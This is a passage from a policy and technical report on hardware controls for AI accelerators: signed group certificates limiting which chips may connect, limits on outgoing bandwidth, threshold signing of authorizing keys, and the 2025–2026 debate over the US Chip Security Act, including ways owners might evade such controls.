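6. **Opening.** If both chips pass, they derive session keys and open the connection at full bandwidth, with encryption and integrity tags. If either fails, the connection stays closed, though each chip can still work alone.

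The owner delivers the group certificate but cannot change it without invalidating the signature. A chip may follow only one group certificate at a time, because a chip in two groups could pass gradients between them at full speed.

If chip 17 fails, the owner asks for version 2 of the certificate, which lists a new chip in its place. The other 71 chips load version 2 while still working under version 1, then switch when training restarts from its last saved state. From then on, they accept the new chip and refuse chip 17.

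Over several months, an owner could falsely report all 72 chips as broken and get approval for 72 replacements, without loading any of the new certificates into the original rack. That rack would keep running under version 1 while the replacements formed a second rack. The two racks could not connect to each other, but the owner would have two groups when the authority had approved only one.

Expiry limits this trick. If a certificate lasts 720 operating hours, the original rack can run for at most 30 days before it needs renewal. But an operating-hours counter stops when the chip is off, so the owner could save those hours for later. To prevent that, the authority could require owners to hand over failed chips.

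If 5 percent of accelerators failed each year, a cluster of 10,000 would need about ten replacements a week. The authority could list a few spares in each certificate to avoid delays, but it would have to count them as members, because nothing in this design would stop a listed spare from being used.

### One list or thousands of permits

The authority could instead sign a separate permit for every pair of chips. A group of n chips has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of permits grows quickly. The last column of this table assumes that each fingerprint takes 32 bytes.

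| Chips in the group | Pair permits | Group certificates | Size of the group's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 1 | 256 bytes |
| 72 | 2,556 | 1 | 2,304 bytes |
| 1,024 (the largest UALink pod) | 523,776 | 1 | 32,768 bytes |

Replacing one chip in a rack of 72 would require the authority to sign 71 new pair permits and withdraw 71 old ones, whereas with a group certificate it would sign one new version. Either way, the chips have to check each other in pairs.

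A more serious weakness is that pair permits can overlap. If A may connect to B and B may connect to C, then B can carry data between A and C. A chain of such permits could join any number of chips.

A group certificate gives every chip the full list of members. Each chip can count the names and reject a list longer than a maximum set in its firmware, without seeing the rest of the cluster. Someone who stole the authorizing key could therefore approve new groups, but none larger than that maximum.

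### The switch or the chip beyond it

In large racks, an accelerator's cable usually leads to a switch. AMD's Helios rack connects its 72 GPUs through six switch trays, each with two switch chips. Connecting every GPU directly to all the others would take far too many links, as ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* explains. If every GPU is wired to all twelve switch chips, checking only immediate neighbours would take 72 × 12 = 864 checks, about a third of the 2,556 needed to check every pair of GPUs.

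To achieve the smaller number, the switch would have to enforce the rule for the chips beyond it, as on a PCIe link stream. Here, it would have to authenticate those chips and store the group certificate. The authority would then depend on the switch maker's firmware as well as the accelerator maker's.

An accelerator should authenticate the accelerator on the other side of the switch. The switch can then forward encrypted data without being able to read it. An owner who reprogrammed the switch or moved its cables could interrupt the traffic but could not add a member to the group.

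A switch that adds up gradients is the exception, because it has to read them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes making such switches full members of the cluster, able to decrypt data, process it and encrypt the result. In the worked design, the group certificate would list each switch by its fingerprint and label it as a switch, so that it would not count towards the maximum number of accelerators.

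### What manufacturers would have to change

The worked design needs four changes from present products.

| Change | Present products | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory mutual authentication | SPDM makes it optional, and Nvidia has not documented a check between GPUs | Firmware, on chips that already have device keys and link encryption |
| Refusal by default | GPUs exchange ordinary NVLink traffic when protection is off | Firmware, if it controls how ports start; otherwise new silicon |
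| Policy in signed firmware | Whoever runs the server chooses the mode | Firmware, and a way to block older versions |
| Persistent membership | Nvidia documents no stored list of permitted peers | Firmware, and on-chip memory that the owner cannot rewind |

Persistent membership means a chip keeps its group membership after a reset, a power cut or a change of driver. Otherwise, an owner could reset the chip and load an old certificate that named a chip the authority had since removed.

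A chip could store the version counter in fuses, as it would a minimum firmware version. Monthly renewals over five years would use 60 versions. At a 5 percent annual failure rate, replacements in a rack of 72 chips would add about 18 more. At one fuse per version, the counter would need fewer than 100 fuses.

### Firmware or new silicon

A firmware update would be the fastest route and could reach Blackwell GPUs already in data centres. Only Nvidia could sign it, and owners would have to install it. To make owners install updates, Petrie and colleagues propose that the guarantee processor block the accelerator unless it receives an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. Nvidia documents no such requirement for its current GPUs.

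Signed firmware can also be vulnerable to someone with physical access to the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an attack that disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks a firmware signature. If the chip has no protection against this, the check can wrongly pass, and the owner could then run firmware that omits the rule.

New silicon could resist such attacks, keep every port closed from power-on and protect the version counter, but it would take much longer. The same report estimates that adding new hardware to all leading accelerator designs might take 1 to 4 years. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began in October 2026, the transition would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Older chips would stay useful for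 longer if growth in AI computing slowed.

Replacing the network card with one that contains a guarantee processor could be quicker and might not need the accelerator manufacturer's help. Modern network cards can already encrypt up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second. But these cards carry traffic between servers and racks, not NVLink traffic, so they could limit what leaves a rack but not which GPUs communicate over NVLink inside it.

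### Slower paths out of the group

The fifth condition requires that no other fast path make the refusal pointless. The group certificate alone does not meet it, because data can still leave through the CPU and a network card. The design therefore also needs the other half of the Fixed Set, a limit on traffic leaving the group.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested such a limit on two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, connected by 100-gigabit Ethernet. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Inference, or running a finished model, sent about 10 kilobytes per second for text and up to about 700 kilobytes per second for images. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second, which leaves room for inference but not ordinary training.

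Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, in which each server trains separately and the servers combine their results only occasionally, in this case every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it still arrived in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the monitor detected. An owner could spread those bursts out, so they also set an alarm for traffic above 2 gigabytes in an hour.

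This evidence is encouraging but limited. The experiment used four GPUs and small models, and the monitoring software ran on the machines it was monitoring, so their owner could easily have falsified its results. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that another group, Amodo, has prototyped limits on server trays using separate processors, which supports Ansari's higher rating for limits outside the chip.

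A calculation shows how much the exact limit matters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use the example of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, with training steps of about 10 seconds. At two bytes per weight, one set of gradients is 1.342 terabytes. To average it around a ring of many racks, each rack must send about twice that, or 2.68 terabytes. If the racks did this every 500 steps, they would train for about 83 minutes between exchanges.

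| Limit on traffic leaving a rack of 72 chips | Time for one exchange |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second for each chip | 37 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte per second for the whole rack | 45 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second for each chip | 10 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second for the whole rack | 31 days |

Applying the limit of 1 gigabyte per second to each chip would make ordinary training, which exchanges results at every step, almost five times slower. But a run that exchanged results only every 500 steps would lose less than 1 percent of its speed. The limit therefore has to be far lower, and it should apply to the group of chips as a whole. If such rare exchanges make the models worse, the authority has some extra margin.

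A limit of 1 megabyte per second would also obstruct legitimate work, because loading a 1.342-terabyte model into the rack would take more than 15 days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, or loading models through a server that the authority trusts. In the worked design, incoming data could stay fast, because gradients have to leave one rack before they can reach another.

Outgoing data is harder to limit because training runs regularly save copies of the model. Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting a model's weights before they leave a device so that only specific devices can decrypt them. A chip could use the same method to save copies at full speed, encrypted for its own group, and apply the limit only to data that others could read. The accelerator, or a component that the owner could not bypass, would have to enforce the rule.

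The limit also depends on the authority knowing about every path out of the rack. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, which proposes a similar limit on pods, calls for cameras, custom server enclosures, random inspections and countermeasures against wireless networking.

Some kinds of training would be hard to stop even then. Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good results, consists largely of inference and needs less communication than ordinary training. LoRA also needs less communication. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither. If such methods improved, the authority would have to lower the limit on racks already in use. It could do this by writing the limit into the group certificate and updating it at each renewal.

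## The policy record: who would hold the authorizing keys

Whoever holds the authorizing key, the private key whose signature lets chips connect, can decide how large a computer someone else may build. No company or government is known to hold such a key for AI accelerators today. Companies do hold related keys, and since 2025 governments have argued publicly about controls that continue after a chip is sold.

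### Who controls the keys now

Nvidia holds most of the important keys for its own GPUs. It signs the certificates that show a GPU is genuine, signs the firmware the GPU runs, and operates the online service that reports revoked certificates. Intel and AMD each control the root of trust for their own processors, so a tenant checking both a confidential virtual machine and its GPU relies on both Nvidia and the processor's maker. The tenant, or an operator acting for it, chooses which attestations to accept.

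None of these powers authorizes two chips to connect. A certificate identifies one chip, and a firmware signature approves a program for every chip of the same model. Revocation warns users about one chip, but only if they check. A tenant's policy protects the tenant's own data. SPDM's certificate slots could store a permit, but Nvidia documents no GPU that requires one to open its links.

Chip makers have had little commercial reason to build such a GPU, because a customer who buys 10,000 accelerators expects all of them to connect. Film companies wanted HDCP's licensing body to shut out unlicensed devices, but accelerator buyers have no similar interest.

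Governments authorize chip exports through legal documents. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences for advanced chips. A licence can restrict who receives a chip and where it goes, but the chip works just as well if smugglers move it elsewhere.

### The manufacturer

If every rack needed a signed group certificate (the list of permitted chips in the worked design), the manufacturer could start signing soonest, because it already has the certificate of every chip it makes. It could revoke a group by declining to renew the group's certificate.

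The manufacturer could also disable chips more thoroughly than anyone else, because it signs their firmware. It would keep this power even if a government agency held the authorizing key. Nvidia, for example, could release firmware that ignored the agency's signature. To prevent that, the chips would have to require both Nvidia's signature and the agency's on each firmware update.

A manufacturer earns more when its customers build larger clusters, so it has a reason to approve requests generously. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". It also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

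If the manufacturer's signing service went offline, existing racks would run until their certificates expired, but new racks and repairs would have to wait. The manufacturer's home government could order it, perhaps secretly, to refuse a particular customer. Someone who stole the authorizing key could approve any group of the manufacturer's chips, and someone who also stole the firmware key could remove the rule. Foreign buyers already accept Nvidia's signed firmware, but they might not accept Nvidia having the power to refuse connections.

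### A national licensing agency

An agency such as BIS could hold the authorizing keys for every manufacturer's chips and tie each group certificate to an export licence. If it withdrew the licence, it would also stop renewing the certificate. It could not rewrite a chip's firmware without the manufacturer's help.

At the failure rate assumed earlier, a million exported accelerators would lead to about 50,000 replacement requests a year, or 137 a day. Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, so software would have to approve routine requests and leave unusual ones to staff.

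A government shutdown can also close the agency that signs the certificates. The US shutdown in late 2025 lasted 43 days, so every 30-day certificate would have expired unless the agency had kept its signing service running.

A buyer would have more reason to fear that the agency's government might openly refuse renewals during a trade dispute than that someone might secretly coerce the agency. A US ally might accept that risk in return for easier purchases, but China would be giving a rival the power to break up its largest clusters.

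Foreign intelligence services would have a strong reason to steal the agency's key. If the chips trusted only that key, the agency could not replace it without replacing the chips. The agency could instead build a root public key into the chips, keep the matching private key offline, and use that private key to sign a new working key every few months.

### The data-centre operator

The operator could approve repairs fastest, because its technicians know which chip failed and which one replaced it. But if the operator is the company under restriction, it would be approving its own connections, so the rule would not restrain it.

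The operator is a better choice to hold the keys when it rents accelerators to someone else. A cloud company could, for example, limit a customer to groups of 72 chips. A higher authority could also restrict the operator's key to a named list of chips and a maximum group size. An outage or a stolen key would then affect only that operator's sites, and a local government that coerced the operator could not get a group larger than the maximum.

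US policy has begun to address rented clusters. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reports that a Commerce Department rule took a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from clusters that could train advanced AI models. A cloud company could use group certificates to show how many accelerators a customer's job could reach, though Eastland doesn't mention any requirement to do so.

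Foreign buyers would probably prefer this arrangement to having a foreign manufacturer or agency hold the keys, as long as they could choose the operator. An authority would have the opposite preference if the buyer controlled the operator.

### Three signatures out of five

Several parties could share the power to approve connections. The simplest way is to store five public keys in each chip and require three valid signatures. A threshold signature achieves the same thing with one public key. Each party holds a share of the private key, and any three can sign together without assembling the whole key.

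The following toy example has a private key of 7. It hides the key in the curve

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².

The five parties receive the values of f at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The key is the value at x = 0. Any three points fix a curve of this kind, so three parties could calculate the key, but two could not. For parties 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is

3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7.

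They don't have to reveal their shares to sign. In a signature scheme called BLS, each party multiplies its share by a value derived from the message. If that value is 10, the three parties send 120, 210 and 340, which combine in the same way:

3 × 120 − 3 × 210 + 340 = 70.

This is 7 × 10, the signature that the whole key would have produced. With numbers this small, anyone could divide 120 by 10 to find a share. BLS instead uses points on an elliptic curve, where multiplication is easy but infeasible to reverse. The parties can also create the shares jointly, so that nobody ever sees the whole key.

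If the threshold is t of n signatures, t dishonest parties can approve a forbidden group, and n − t + 1 can block a legitimate one by refusing to sign. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier. With a threshold of three of five, either abuse takes three parties. If all five had to sign, any one of them could stop every renewal.

Suppose each party has a 5 percent chance of losing its share to a thief, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five lose theirs is about 0.1 percent. The same calculation applies to outages. But the risks would not be independent if three parties used the same software or were subject to the same government.

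Who holds the shares matters as much as the threshold. If the US and China each appointed two keyholders and a neutral body held the fifth share, neither country could approve or block a group alone. The neutral body would decide whenever the two countries disagreed, so both would have a reason to pressure it.

Rival governments would be more likely to accept this arrangement than the other three, but they would still depend on the manufacturer. Even if three keyholders sign honestly, their signatures have no effect if the firmware doesn't check them. China would probably want to inspect the firmware, which an open-source design like that of Petrie and colleagues would allow.

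### Permission fixed at sale, or a licence that expires

If permission is fixed at sale, the manufacturer permanently records the group's members before delivery. Nobody can later withdraw the permission, deliberately or by mistake. An expiring licence lets the key holder change its mind, but the owner depends on the key holder for as long as the chips are in use.

| | Permission fixed at sale | Licence that expires |
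|---|---|---|
| Repair | Only spares listed at sale can replace failed chips | The key holder adds the replacement to a new version |
| Resale | A complete rack keeps its permission under any owner; a chip sold alone cannot join another group | The key holder can approve or refuse the new owner at renewal |
| Wrongful refusal | A chip left off the list by mistake may need physical replacement | The key holder can correct the mistake, but can also stop a whole rack by mistake |

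The main weakness of fixing permissions at sale is that failed chips need replacing. A rack of 72 chips would need about 18 spares over five years. If the manufacturer listed those spares as permitted peers in advance, the owner could run all 90 chips at once. Without spares, the rack would lose about a quarter of its chips over that time.

Expiring licences have to last long enough to outlast an outage. If a licence lasts 30 days and the rack renews it every week, it always has at least 23 days left, so the key holder can be offline for that long without stopping a rack. With shorter licences, the key holder can act sooner against a stolen identity but has less time to fix an outage.

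Wrongful refusals could also be expensive. Leaving 10,000 accelerators idle would cost $480,000 a day at the hourly price assumed earlier. The key holder could issue a temporary licence during an appeal, but an owner might use it to finish a forbidden training run before the appeal ended. The small-cluster fallback suggested by Petrie and colleagues would reduce the loss without allowing such a run.

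Permissions fixed at the time of sale seem better suited to exports to a rival country, because the buyer would not have to trust the seller's government after delivery. Expiring licences make more sense between countries that trust each other enough to settle disputes about renewal.

### China's objection to the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a GPU that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that the H20 could be tracked and turned off remotely, and demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks".

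According to a report by the state news agency Xinhua, carried in China Daily (2025), the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking on exported chips and said that US AI experts had described tracking and remote-shutdown technologies for Nvidia chips as mature. These statements do not show that Nvidia had built such technologies into the H20.

An Nvidia spokesperson denied that its chips have backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". The company then published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) identifies the post's author as Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., who called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

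Reber objected to controls that can remotely disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. A published rule, fixed at sale and checked inside the rack, would not fit that description. An expiring licence comes much closer, because the key holder could break up a cluster by refusing to renew the licence, without sending the chips a command. The user would know about the licence but might be unable to avoid it.

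The H20 dispute is the best available evidence of how China would respond to a permitted-peers rule. China's regulator objected to a feature that Nvidia said did not exist, so it would probably object more strongly to a documented feature under US control.

### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the US legislation that comes closest to requiring controls on AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a version in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

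In June, Huizenga proposed adding a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The revised text is weaker than the 2025 bill in several ways.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement for exported chips | A mechanism that verifies the chip's location | A mechanism that shows whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
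| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it considers appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Disabling chips | Commerce must study ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips | No direction to require kill switches or geofencing |

Under the June text, chip security mechanisms can include on-site audits, signal-based location checks, and statements from a reliable company that it still controls its chips. Commerce can waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness and other conditions are met.

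The location check would use some of the same technology as a permitted-peers rule. Transformer describes a server at a known location that sends a signal to a GPU, which replies with its authenticated identity. As with HDCP's locality check, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the GPU is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. But the check doesn't show which other chips the GPU is working with.

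Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March committee text calls for "periodic" audits. These need not be unannounced, so owners could move chips before inspectors arrive. The June text also uses the word "periodic". The same weakness would affect inspections for tampered accelerators.

By July, the Act and two other chip bills were due to go into the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection that month. In November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate version included all three bills and that the Trump administration had not endorsed them.

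According to Eastland's unnamed sources, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the three bills in the final defence package. The sources said the bills had changed little. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act was likely to become law.

### No requirement to control permitted peers

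Neither text of the Chip Security Act requires an accelerator to check whether it may connect to another. The June text excludes chips that mainly route network traffic, so it would probably not cover the switches that a permitted-peers rule might depend on. It also excludes accelerators inside the United States, where many of the largest training clusters are.

The other bills have different purposes. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access by Chinese firms. The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment. *Stop Stealing Our Chips*, which passed the Senate in May 2026, would reward whistleblowers with 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. None of these accounts mentions a rule about which chips may connect.

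Commerce could still consider such a rule later. Under the June text, it would have two years to study ways to prevent unauthorized use of chips, and could require further mechanisms within another two. If the Act passed in December 2026, those requirements could take until the end of 2030.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes is weaker than a ban. The clause says only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality. A permitted-peers rule would hinder functionality by design, so Commerce would have no instruction to impose one and would probably face a legal challenge if it tried.

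The Act could also help by having Commerce recommend whether chips with security mechanisms should qualify for more flexible export rules. RAND's Fixed Set proposal offered a similar bargain.

### Arguments over embedded controls

Supporters of embedded controls point to how much smuggling paper licences fail to stop. Researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Once chips have disappeared through a shell company, a licence does little, but a control inside each chip could still limit what the new owner does with it.

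Some evidence suggests that manufacturers can build at least the simpler controls. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, said that Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could meet the Act's tracking requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But in March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called those requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

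Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia's later actions support his account. Eastland reports that Nvidia announced it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. This is evidence that tracking is feasible, but not that Nvidia could make its GPUs refuse unapproved peers.

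Security is a serious objection to a permitted-peers rule. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that mandatory location verification could create new vulnerabilities in US chips and the systems that use them. A permitted-peers rule would also introduce vulnerabilities. An attacker who could forge a refusal might stop a hospital's or a power company's accelerators from working together. Open review and fixing permissions at sale would reduce the danger, but any code that can refuse connections can still block legitimate ones.

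Buyers might also turn to other suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

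The satellite example is a reasonable warning, but Huawei's growth is weak evidence about embedded controls, because no permitted-peers rule was in force and the US was already restricting sales to China. A restricted chip might be an improvement for a buyer who cannot legally get Nvidia's best chips, but a buyer who can already get unrestricted ones would have a reason to consider other suppliers, especially if a foreign government held the authorizing key.
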